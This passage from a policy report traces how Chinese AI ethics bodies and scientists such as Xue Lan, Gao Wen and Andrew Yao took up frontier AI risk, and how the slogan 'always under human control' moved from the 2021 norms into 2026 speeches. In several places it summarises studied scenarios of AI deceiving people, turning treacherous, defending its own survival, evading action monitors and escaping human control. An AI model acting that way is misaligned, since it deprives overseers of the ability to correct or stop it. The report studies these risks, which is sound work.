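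Logogram considers this paper one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of AGI, but finds it confused. Huang and colleagues propose giving AGI human values through evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program through repeated variation and selection, then conclude in the next paragraph that the only real route is to emulate a whole human brain. Still, the paper is a fairly rare example of work on loss of control from before ChatGPT by someone who also sat on an ethics committee.

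Huang later signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. By mid-2025 he was arguing that people should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. He has also called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubted that this was realistic. Despite his long-standing concern, his own institute, BAAI, has not been a major producer of safety research, according to Logogram.

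**Zhou Bowen** spent over a decade at IBM in the United States, then led AI work at JD.com, and now runs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou says he has been thinking about AGI since 2016, but his public work on safety is more recent. He is best known for the "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety and capabilities should improve at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. Zhou introduced it soon after METR, an American group that evaluates AI systems, published a similar graph, and Logogram suspects that METR influenced him.

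The paper on the 45-degree idea also sorts safety methods into three layers. The first uses training to make a system behave roughly as people want. The second lets people intervene in the system and correct it, and in the third the system reflects on its own actions and on human values. Logogram considers this more an outline of research areas than a plan. It also finds little novelty in SafeWork-R1 because the training resembles what other leading developers do, though Zhou presents the project as a move from making AI safe to making safe AI. But Logogram credits his laboratory with some of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities. In this area Zhou has done more than Huang, although he took up the subject later, at least in public.

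**Xue Lan** is a scholar of public policy and crisis management whose stated views changed more gradually. In 2020 he talked mainly about privacy. At the March 2024 China Development Forum, an annual conference run by a State Council research center, he listed five challenges in governing AI risk, according to the forum's record. These included that the law moves more slowly than the technology, that misuse costs much less than prevention, and that companies and officials sometimes share a "common ignorance" of the dangers. These challenges apply to deepfakes as much as to weapons.

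Xue was much more specific by 2026. Yicai's *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026), roughly "AI is racing ahead: how do we hit the brakes?", summarizes a conversation with him about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves with less and less human help. Xue suggested technical red lines, similar to the international safety standards in nuclear non-proliferation. The article also mentions that he was among the scholars who called for a "safety brake" on AI in *Science* in 2024.

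In an October 2026 essay on global AI governance, Xue wrote that countries should prevent the use of AI to design chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, protect critical infrastructure from AI attacks, and prevent loss of control over AI. He proposed that the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body launched in Shanghai in July, devote its first working groups to these goals. He also wanted countries to recognize each other's safety tests, because a model can currently pass under one system with no way to check the result against another.

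It is hard to judge how much of this is Xue's own view. Logogram points out that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the Party but have considerable freedom where the leadership hasn't decided. Much of the October essay praises Xi's July speech on AI, and the demand to keep AI under human control appears there as China's consistent position. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, notes that the Party newspaper People's Daily also interviewed Xue about AI risks that summer. His warnings are therefore consistent with official policy. The detailed proposals on testing are a better guide to his own priorities.

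There is much less evidence about the views of Li, Gao and Yin. Li's 2019 remark was skeptical in tone, but it was about AI in general, and he may have changed his mind since. Gao was mainly worried about harms that could hold back AI's development. Any of the three may have said more about frontier risk in less prominent places. Still, their cases show that serving on the committee didn't automatically make someone a public voice on frontier risk.

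### What became of the committee

The committee's last major document seems to have been the ethical norms of September 2021. The committee formally survived MOST's 2023 reorganization. Fudan University's biography *Xue Lan* (July 2026) and Tsinghua University's page about Xue still list him as the committee's director. Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* calls him its chair, and BrainCog lists Zeng as a member from 2019, with no end date.

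However, nobody seems to have reported a meeting since 2023. Titles in biographies are poor evidence that the committee is still active, because people have little reason to delete an honor from a web page. A Shanghai broadcaster's program note from July 2026 called Xue one of the core designers of China's AI ethics norms, governance principles and development strategy, but didn't mention the committee. The most likely explanation is that MOST stopped using the committee without formally abolishing it, though it could also be meeting without publicity.

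If the committee did become inactive around 2023, it can't have done much as a body to bring frontier risk into Chinese policy, because most of that happened afterwards. Its members could still do so through their other posts.

### Did membership make a difference?

People of similar standing who weren't on the committee provide a rough comparison. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua, wasn't a member, but in a 2022 speech he said that people had "already lost control" of AI while it was still rudimentary, by which he meant that neural networks were hard to control. He has since warned that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Zhang took an interest in the problem without a seat on MOST's committee, though he also has a commercial reason to stress it, as chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products.

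Two of the people behind CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, were also absent from the 2019 roster. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) names them, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, alongside Xue. The comparison is loose, since all three outsiders came to notice here because they spoke up about risk or helped build an institution. A fair test would need a list of equally eminent people drawn up without looking at their views on risk. Still, these cases show that the committee wasn't the only route into work on frontier risk.

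Singer and colleagues instead trace the turn to a small group of Chinese scientists who were worried in the late 2010s. They argue that invitations to international events, such as the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, then made the subject respectable as a policy priority. Zeng and Huang fit the first part of this account well. Both were also obvious choices for an ethics committee. They were prominent scientists who thought about where AI was heading, which could easily explain both their interest in advanced AI and their membership.

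Selection is an even bigger problem with Xue. MOST had already put him on its 27-member strategic advisory committee for AI in November 2017. By Murphy's count, he was one of only two members listed simply as professors. The others were 17 members of China's national academies, three researchers and five people from industry. Xue is also a counsellor to the State Council. With those connections, he would probably have had a role in AI safety policy even without the governance committee.

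Xue is the member whom the committee is most likely to have influenced. Unlike Zeng and Huang, he doesn't seem to have written about AGI before 2019, and he spent that spring drafting principles with both of them. He could have first taken the risks of advanced AI seriously then. But his clearest statements on the subject date from 2024 and later, after the international meetings had begun, and those meetings are at least as good an explanation for his views. A record of who proposed the last sentence of the eighth principle, and whether Xue, as chairman, needed persuading, would help settle the question, but no such record seems to be public.

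## The 2021 Ethical Norms and the rule that humans stay in control

The expert committee's most influential sentence is its call to ensure that AI is always under human control, in the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence of September 25, 2021. The same sentence appears in China's 2023 proposal for global AI governance and in a speech Xi gave in July 2026. It is the clearest verbal link between the ethics work and frontier risk, although the committee may not have been thinking about frontier risk when it wrote the sentence.

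### What the norms ask for

The norms have 25 articles and cover the management, research and development, supply, and use of AI. The Chinese text counts policymaking and lawmaking as management, so the norms also apply to officials, and Article 7 forbids them to use their power in ways that violate people's rights.

Six basic requirements apply to everyone: advance human well-being, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, take responsibility for what it does, and learn about AI ethics. The last requirement includes neither underestimating nor exaggerating ethical risks. Eighteen specific requirements follow, with five for managers, four for developers, four for suppliers and five for users.

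Most of the eighteen are ordinary good practice. Developers should improve their data and use ethics review to catch bias. Suppliers should tell people when a product uses AI and give them an easy way to opt out. A few are closer to frontier risk. Managers should study the potential risks of AI development and set up early warning systems. Developers should make their systems more predictable and controllable, and suppliers should prepare for emergencies and be ready to help others intervene in a system. These measures would be as useful to a company running self-driving taxis as to a laboratory worried about loss of control.

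The committee attached no penalties to the norms. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a partial translation from a research center at Georgetown University, points out that the document doesn't explain how anyone would enforce it. The committee made itself responsible for interpreting the norms and guiding their use, but that can't have helped much if it stopped meeting around 2023. Other institutions "may" write more detailed rules. AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an entry in an online collection of AI policies, lists the norms as proposed but not enacted, even though Article 25 put them into effect on the day they were published.

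### The controllability article

The sentence about human control comes at the end of the fourth basic requirement in Article 3. Before it, the committee wrote that people should have full power to make their own decisions and the right to choose whether to accept an AI service. People should also be able to withdraw from an interaction with AI, or halt an AI system, at any time.

CSET translates the last of these as a right to "terminate" AI systems, while AGORA has "suspend". "Suspend" is closer, because the Chinese verb, 中止, usually means to break something off or suspend it. A verb pronounced the same way, 终止, means to end something for good. The difference hardly matters for a chatbot, but it could matter for a dangerous system, because a right to suspend it leaves open whether anyone should shut it down permanently.

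It's also unclear who holds these rights. An individual customer can refuse a service or leave a conversation, but a single passenger presumably shouldn't be able to halt the system that schedules a railway. The committee wrote only that "humans" have the rights, without explaining who decides when people disagree. The committee also treated halting a system as a question of permission. People who study loss of control worry that a capable system might resist a shutdown, because it can't achieve its goal once it's switched off. In that case a right to halt the system would be of little use without a reliable technical way to do it, which Article 3 doesn't require developers to provide.

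AGORA's English version also requires that AI always be under "meaningful human control", but the Chinese has no word for "meaningful". AGORA took the translation from the website of committee member Zeng Yi's research center. In debates about autonomous weapons, the phrase usually means that a person with enough time and information makes the real decision to attack. If Zeng's colleagues added the word on purpose, they probably understood the sentence as a demand for proper human oversight of particular systems. But a translator may just have used a familiar English phrase.

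### The sentence from 2021 to 2026

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposal for how countries should govern AI, on October 18, 2023. According to the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), he did so at the opening of that year's Belt and Road Forum. The Chinese texts of the Initiative and of Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, both contain the 2021 sentence character for character. The wording changed only in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington.

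| Date | Text | Chinese wording | Close translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 25, 2021 | Ethical Norms, Article 3 | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | ensure that AI is always under human control |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Identical | Identical |
| July 17, 2026 | Xi's World AI Conference speech | Identical | Identical |
| September 24, 2026 | Xi's welcome speech at the White House | 确保人工智能发展始终受控于人、造福于民 | ensure that AI development is always controlled by people and benefits the people |
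| September 24, 2026 | Chinese summary of the talks with Trump | 要保持人类对人工智能技术的管控 | maintain human management and control of AI technology |

The official English versions translate the matching Chinese wording differently. AI "always remains under human control" in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), but "is always under human control" in Xinhua's English text of the July 2026 speech. A reader who compared only the English might think somebody had edited the sentence.

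Other wording in the Initiative also comes from the committee. Its first proposal makes the common well-being of humanity the goal of AI development, and social security and respect for human rights and interests its precondition. The committee's 2019 principles use the same Chinese phrases for both. The Initiative also calls for AI that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust, and Article 12 of the 2021 norms lists these four terms in the same order, with two others among them.

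The identical sentence is strong evidence of borrowing, especially since the Initiative shares several other phrases with the same committee's work. The phrase "human control" alone would be too common to show this. Whoever drafted the Initiative almost certainly had the committee's texts at hand, so the ethics work supplied the language China's leader later used to talk about controlling AI. This doesn't show that the drafters had thought about loss of control, because officials writing a diplomatic proposal in a hurry have good reason to reuse sentences the government has already approved.

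The sentence stayed the same, but its context changed. In 2021 it ended a list of people's rights. In 2023 it became a duty of organizations that develop AI, in a paragraph on testing systems according to their level of risk. The Initiative does not include the rights to refuse, withdraw or halt.

By July 2026, the sentence on human control appeared in a discussion of AI's dangers. Xi used it after calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response and measures against misuse. Near the end of the speech, he added that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures to prevent 失控, the Chinese term for loss of control. The term can also mean, more loosely, that things are getting out of hand, but its use here makes a frontier-risk reading of the whole speech much more natural. Directly after the sentence on human control, though, Xi complained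 about countries "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably referring to American export controls.

The wording changes in Washington probably don't mean much. In Xinhua's text of the welcome speech, the new wording forms a matched pair of four-character phrases, a style speechwriters like. Xinhua's summary of the talks drops "always", but summaries leave words out. Two different versions on one day look more like loose paraphrase than a change of policy. Both texts do use the verb 管控, to manage and control, which suggests governments supervising an industry more than users switching off a product. In the speech, Xi gave that job to China and the United States, as the two major AI powers.

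### Was it about frontier risk in 2021?

Sheehan calls the 2021 norms the "first hint" that specific concerns about frontier AI safety were entering Chinese policy discussions, because keeping AI under human control is a central concern of people who work on AI safety. But Sheehan notes that the norms were soft law from one ministry and didn't necessarily represent the views of the Party leadership. In Sheehan's account, the leadership didn't endorse the principle until October 2023, through the Initiative.

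Sheehan's "first" is hard to defend because the two sets of principles from 2019 already had clauses on superintelligence and more advanced AI. He may leave out the Beijing principles because they didn't come from a ministry, but the other set came from the same committee as the norms.

The committee became less explicit about advanced AI between 2019 and 2021. It introduced the norms as a more detailed version of the 2019 principles and kept "agile governance" as a heading. In 2019, the text under that heading ended with the sentence on more advanced AI. In Article 5 of the 2021 norms, the committee instead asks managers to recognize both the potential and the limits of AI and to stay realistic. Article 8 still mentions "potential risks", but these are now the risks of AI development in general. Removing the only sentence that clearly referred to frontier risk suggests that the committee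 did not intend the norms to bring it into policy.

In the introduction to the norms, the drafters wrote that they had considered society's ethical concerns about privacy, bias, discrimination, fairness "and so on". Article 1 has a similar list. "And so on" leaves room for other concerns, but the drafters would probably have named catastrophic risk if addressing it had been a major purpose of the document.

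Another objection is that "controllable", the word in the requirement's heading, was also an official term for sovereign control over technology. A 2021 paper on AI ethics regulation by Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen appeared in a special journal section on AI that is *zizhu kekong* (independent and controllable) in this sense. Gao also co-wrote a paper that year warning of a catastrophic intelligence explosion, so one scientist could easily be familiar with both ideas. But the sovereign meaning doesn't fit the sentence itself. An American system with an American operator is under human control, even if China has no say over it. The rights to refuse and withdraw would also be an odd way to express a worry about foreign suppliers.

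In 2021 the sentence was probably mainly about people keeping the final say over the AI products they use or operate. It took on its frontier meaning later, as officials repeated it in texts about more serious dangers. Sheehan is therefore more convincing about the sentence's later meaning than about its original one. A frontier meaning in 2021 is still possible, since two committee members, Zeng and Huang Tiejun, had already written about AGI, and the words "always" and "humans" are broad enough to cover it.

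### What the sentence commits China to

Read strictly, the requirement that AI always be under human control means that nobody should build a system that people don't know how to control. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that even the world's leading AI scientists don't know how to keep the technology safe as it becomes more powerful. On this reading, China would therefore have to stop short of superintelligence until somebody solved the problem.

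None of the five texts draws that conclusion. They don't define control, set a test for it, name a level of capability at which developers should stop, or give any agency the job of deciding whether control has failed. The Initiative is also a list of suggestions to other countries, and the ministry introduced it as such. Chinese officials can repeat the sentence and push for faster development without contradicting themselves, as long as they assume that methods of control will keep up.

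The requirement is more concrete in a few lower-level documents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes joint guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behavior. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions, which is close to the original meaning of Article 3. The Hunan provincial government's *China Issues Guideline for AI Ethics Governance* (2026) notes that controllability is also a criterion in the 2026 ethics review guideline.

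In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) asks whose control Xi has in mind. Lee, who works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group focused on technological competition, argues that the Chinese authorities' most immediate worry is that AI could weaken the Party's command over information, data and social order. Lee's main example is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security, which included the danger that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest.

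This is a fair account of the security ministry's priorities, but it's less convincing as an interpretation of the sentence. In 2021 the committee gave ordinary people rights against AI systems, and by implication against the companies and offices that run them. Lee's reading is still possible, because a system under the Party's control is also under human control. Someone worried about catastrophe and someone worried about censorship could both support the sentence, which may be partly why it has lasted.

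### The answer to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, when American AI executives were calling for slower development, China's leaders had an occasion to say what human control requires. On September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that argued for slowing the development of new models. He also argued that America's ability to slow down depended on its lead over authoritarian governments, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party, and called for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

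The official response was hostile. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the essay "fearmongering", and the Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry saw the essay as proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a researcher quoted in the Global Times, pointed out that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian, a researcher from the Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan heads, noted in the same newspaper that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

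Two days later the newspaper applied the same argument to Americans who opposed a slowdown. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who thought both camps wanted to contain China. If both slowing down and speeding up count as containment, the complaint is mostly about American intentions rather than the right speed for AI.

Sheehan and Zhuang reach a similar conclusion in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026). They find that the official replies overwhelmingly addressed how Amodei had talked about China, and argue that the Party will always respond to an attack on itself before it considers the proposal that comes with it. Among Chinese technologists and policy experts, they find skepticism rather than rejection. Some doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. In private conversations, some influential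 members of China's AI policy community said they were increasingly worried about frontier risk and interested in a slower pace as one response, but Sheehan and Zhuang say the wider community is "in no way embracing" the idea.

Earlier statements from the AI industry offer a rough check on their explanation. In June and July 2026, Anthropic executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, but the government did not comment on them. It reacted only when a proposal came with an attack on the Party and a demand for export controls. This supports the view that the September replies weren't a considered rejection of slowing down. But the government didn't welcome the earlier statements either, and its silence may mean only that it saw no need to respond.

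Lee offers a deeper reason to doubt that China would slow down. Lee thinks Americans are debating safety against speed, while the Chinese are debating control against speed, and neither side in China has much interest in a pause. The security agencies want tighter management of information, and the economic ministries want people to adopt AI quickly. A State Council program aims for AI agents and similar products to reach over 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Lee finds a smaller community in China that worries about frontier risk, but thinks it has far less power than either group. Chen's essay is consistent with Lee's account, since the minister's remedies were stronger Party leadership, better monitoring and more domestic technology.

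These explanations are compatible. The insult to the Party explains the tone and timing of the official replies, while Lee's account of the bureaucracy suggests that a politer proposal would also have struggled.

Twelve days after Amodei's essay, Xi spoke about human control at the White House. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasted Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs. But the two governments were close on speed, and neither agreed to slow AI development. Lee reports that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China did too. The White House announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's summary reports that Xi supported continued dialogue and joint work against misuse, but it doesn't mention the channel.

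The language became stronger in November. *Trump on superintelligence* (Thibodeau, 2026) describes an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, which warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, though some readers may take it as the journal's own view. The article doesn't call for slower development. A few days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", which the short Chinese record of the meeting barely explains.

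## Chinese scientists' warnings about advanced AI and the international meetings of 2023 and 2024

The *Qiushi* article of November 2026 was far from the first Chinese text about an intelligence explosion that could threaten human survival. Gao Wen, one of China's most influential computer scientists, co-wrote a paper on the subject in 2021. Neither Gao nor Andrew Yao, probably the most prominent Chinese scientist to warn of extreme risks from AI, sat on the expert committee. People like them, with help from colleagues abroad, may have brought frontier risk to the government's attention without going through the ethics bodies. Much of the record fits this account, although committee members also appear repeatedly in that record.

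### Gao Wen and the 2021 paper on AGI

Gao directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a major AI research center, and was a dean at Peking University. As of 2024, he was the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, according to Sheehan. Murphy lists him on the strategic advisory committee that MOST set up in 2017, so he had a way to advise the ministry outside its ethics work.

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) begins its argument with self-improvement. People design the first version of an AGI and the rules by which it develops. Once the system can write those rules itself, it may do so much more efficiently than people can, and each improvement speeds up the next. The paper borrows an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which tasks form a landscape, with harder tasks on higher ground,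 and a rising sea covers whatever computers can already do. The critical point comes when the water reaches the task of designing intelligence. Machines then replace people in AI research, and an intelligence explosion could take their abilities far past the human level.

A very capable system isn't necessarily dangerous, so Liu and colleagues also consider whether people could control it. They see no need to worry while AI is weak and controllable, but they think it would be hard to tell whether a conscious AI that surpassed people at everything would keep obeying them. Good behavior in early tests wouldn't prove that it would, because a system that can form its own strategies might act differently later. They conclude that if an intelligence explosion happens, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

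The last step of the argument is the weakest. The same researchers say in their introduction that it is unknown whether AGI's decisions will affect human survival. "Default" suggests they mean catastrophe unless somebody prevents it, but they don't really explain why disobedience would lead to catastrophe rather than a lesser harm. They also rely on consciousness, which the argument doesn't need, because a system could pursue the wrong goal very effectively without being conscious.

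Their countermeasures fall into two stages. During research, they want developers to make models easier to interpret and to standardize designs, training methods, data and security. They think it's extremely difficult to constrain the part of a system that holds its values, so they would add explicit rules to the part that chooses actions and check each action against them. A separate monitor would watch for behavior that departs from human values and interrupt it. This approach could work well on a system weaker than its overseers, but a superintelligence might find actions that satisfy every rule and still do harm.

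Once AGI is in use, they suggest shaping what it wants, and review four ways of doing so:

- giving it rules or goals directly
- limiting its ambitions
- starting with a system whose motives are acceptable and then making it smarter
- specifying a process by which it works out the right norms for itself

They see problems with most of these. For instance, a system meant to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles. They also recommend international cooperation and training more specialists. They say people should design a "controlled intelligence explosion" rather than stop, which is hard to reconcile with their advice, a few sentences earlier, that AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative.

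Most of these ideas came from abroad. The four approaches, the "treacherous turn" (an AI that cooperates until it is strong enough not to) and the controlled explosion all come from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sheehan also finds the arguments familiar and thinks the paper matters because of Gao's influence. The researchers wrote that China lagged behind international work on AGI security, and that Chinese academics and companies cared more about development.

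The paper on AGI risk had some ties to the ethics work. Huang Tiejun, a member of the expert committee, was one of its seven authors. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded it through a project on AI security and technological self-reliance, which also produced Liu, Yang and Gao (2021), *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China*. That paper covers problems that had already appeared, such as public trust, data security and who is responsible for what AI does. Gao is the only author the two papers share.

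Nothing suggests that the expert committee prompted the AGI paper. Huang was already arguing about AGI in 2018, when he replied in a Chinese computing magazine to an article by Zhou Zhihua, a computer scientist at Nanjing University. Zhou had advised against actively researching AGI.

In 2020 Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity specialist best known for helping to build China's internet filtering system, warned that AI systems might come to defend a "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). In the same year Wang Yanyu, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for the history of science, called for a new academic field devoted to AI risk. Wang listed the failure of ethical constraints among the reasons existing governance would struggle to contain future dangers.

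### Andrew Yao and the ethics bodies

Yao won the Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computer science. He spent thirty years at American universities before moving to Tsinghua in 2004, where he founded an elite program called the Yao Class. Sheehan dates Yao's first public references to AI safety to around 2020 but doesn't quote them, so it's unclear whether Yao was already talking about catastrophic risks.

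At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people, and Singer and colleagues quote his warning that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." In June 2025 he predicted that large models, once intelligent enough, would deceive people. That remark appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence.

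Yao was on neither the expert committee nor the 2017 advisory committee. His closest post to an ethics role is at Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). According to I-AIIG's *Overview*, Tsinghua approved the institute in April 2020, Xue Lan heads it, and Yao chairs its academic committee. The institute studies global AI governance, so it isn't strictly an ethics body, but Xue also chaired the ethics work at MOST.

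I-AIIG's *Academic Committee* also lists Gao Wen, the AI pioneer Zhang Bo, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu who now leads a Tsinghua research institute. Another member is Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, a leading Western voice on AI safety. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Russell were three of the four people who convened the main dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists on extreme risks in 2023.

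This is probably the best evidence here that the ethics work made the turn to frontier risk easier, since Xue's institute may have brought these people together. But the list has no dates, so Russell could have joined after the dialogue began. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, as heads of two Tsinghua institutes, also had little need for Xue to introduce them.

### What ChatGPT changed

Chinese scientists had considered catastrophic risk from AI before ChatGPT, but its release brought them a much larger audience. According to Sheehan, the subject was still marginal in China's technical and policy debates in 2022. Discussion grew quickly in the first half of 2023, and Yao spoke about the risk more often and with more urgency.

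Company leaders also warned about advanced AI. On May 26, 2023, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told a forum in Beijing that people must avoid losing control of it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* calls this the first public reference to loss of control by the head of a major Chinese technology company, as far as its staff knew. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, is a well-placed source but not a detached one, because it helped organize some of the events it reports on.

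That August, a group of legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences also took up the subject, publishing an unofficial draft of an AI law that would require permits for the riskiest systems. Applicants would need staff who understood human supervision, and people would have to be able to take over from an automated service at any point. But the binding rules on generative AI that the CAC had issued a month earlier didn't cover loss of control.

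Technical research also increased. In the autumn, teams at Tianjin University and elsewhere published long surveys of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Gao Wen co-wrote one. Sheehan notes that Chinese safety research came mostly from top universities, with relatively little from the leading AI companies, and often built on work done at Western ones.

### The statements and meetings

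Foreign nonprofits organized the two open letters of spring 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published the call for a six-month pause that Huang signed. MIRI notes that Zeng Yi signed it too. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng also signed this statement. Singer and colleagues mention other leading Chinese academics and people from industry among the signatories, without naming them.

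The first big event inside China followed on June 10, when BAAI's annual conference included a full day on AI safety and alignment, co-hosted by Concordia AI. Yao and Russell discussed how countries might cooperate before an arms race over AGI began. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Chinese researchers to help with alignment, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explained why superintelligence might arrive sooner than he had once thought. Huang, then BAAI's dean, said people knew so little about building safe AI that they couldn't end the discussion.

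BAAI already had a record in AI ethics when it hosted the first large Chinese forum on frontier risk, having led the release of the Beijing AI Principles four years earlier. But it is mainly a technical institute, and its conference would have been an obvious place for such a forum even if BAAI had never published any principles.

In July, Zeng and China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, both spoke at the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI. Zeng warned of human extinction but doubted that generative AI was really intelligent. Zhang Jun called for people to keep the ability "to press the stop button at critical moments" and accused an unnamed developed country of seeking technological hegemony.

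The statement with the clearest overlap with the expert committee was a paper on managing AI risks that twenty-four researchers published in October. It appeared in *Science* the following May as "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". The researchers warned that autonomous systems could adopt harmful goals, deceive people and gain influence until humans permanently lost control. They wanted governments to register the most advanced models and test them for dangerous capabilities, and large companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. They addressed older concerns alongside frontier risk, calling for action on current harms such as discrimination.

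Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* lists four Chinese co-authors of this paper: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue and Gao Qiqi. Xue and Gao Qiqi were both on the expert committee. Counting Gao Qiqi's co-authorship, at least five of the committee's seven original members have publicly addressed frontier risk.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) also began that October, at Ditchley Park in England. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Russell convened the meeting with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner. The participants thought that misuse and loss of control together might pose an existential risk within decades. They proposed that governments agree on red lines and that anyone whose system crossed one should have to immediately shut down every copy of it.

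At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants worked out what the red lines should be. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. It should also be unable to mislead its developers or regulators about whether it might cross one of these lines. The signatories included Peng Zhang, the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and HongJiang Zhang, whom Wasil and Durgin list as BAAI's chairman. Xue signed two of the first three IDAIS statements.

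The Chinese government itself signed only one of these texts, a declaration from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on November 1 and 2, 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the declaration, which recognized the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, represented China. People from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI also attended.

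| Date | Statement or meeting | Chinese participants named in the sources | From the 2019 committee | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter calling for a pause | Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun | Both | MIRI; Logogram |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Zeng Yi | Zeng | Singer and colleagues |
| June 2023 | BAAI safety forum (speakers) | Andrew Yao, Huang Tiejun | Huang | Concordia AI |
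| October 2023 | "Managing extreme AI risks" | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Gao Qiqi | Xue, Gao | Concordia AI |
| October 2023 and March 2024 | First two IDAIS meetings | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, HongJiang Zhang, Peng Zhang, Xue Lan | At least Xue, at one or both | Singer and colleagues; Wasil and Durgin |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Chinese government, represented by Wu Zhaohui | None | Concordia AI |

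So people from the ethics committee were involved when frontier risk entered Chinese governance research. At least one took part in every item in the table except the intergovernmental declaration. But they took part as individuals, and no source describes the committee discussing any of these texts. The organizers, mostly from outside the committee, were American nonprofits, Concordia AI, and Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang with their Western colleagues.

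By mid-2024 the scientists disagreed publicly about how urgent the risk was. At that year's World AI Conference, Gao Wen described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, another member of the 2019 committee, wanted researchers to shift quickly toward safety work. Gao's position is a little odd, because he had put his name to a stark warning three years earlier. He may have thought all along that catastrophe was likely if AGI arrived, but that it wouldn't arrive soon.

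### Did the ideas spread through scientists?

Two explanations for the turn to frontier risk don't involve the ethics bodies, and researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, offer evidence for both. The first is that Chinese scientists picked up ideas about extreme risk from colleagues abroad and brought them back to China.

Singer and colleagues draw on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. They argue that a Chinese scientist who had signed a statement with Turing Award winners, or attended a summit with ministers, could present AI safety at home as a serious policy question. They describe one case of fairly direct influence at BAAI's June 2024 conference, where comments by Max Tegmark, an American physicist who campaigns on AI risk, led several Chinese panelists to say they would welcome a Chinese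 AI safety institute.

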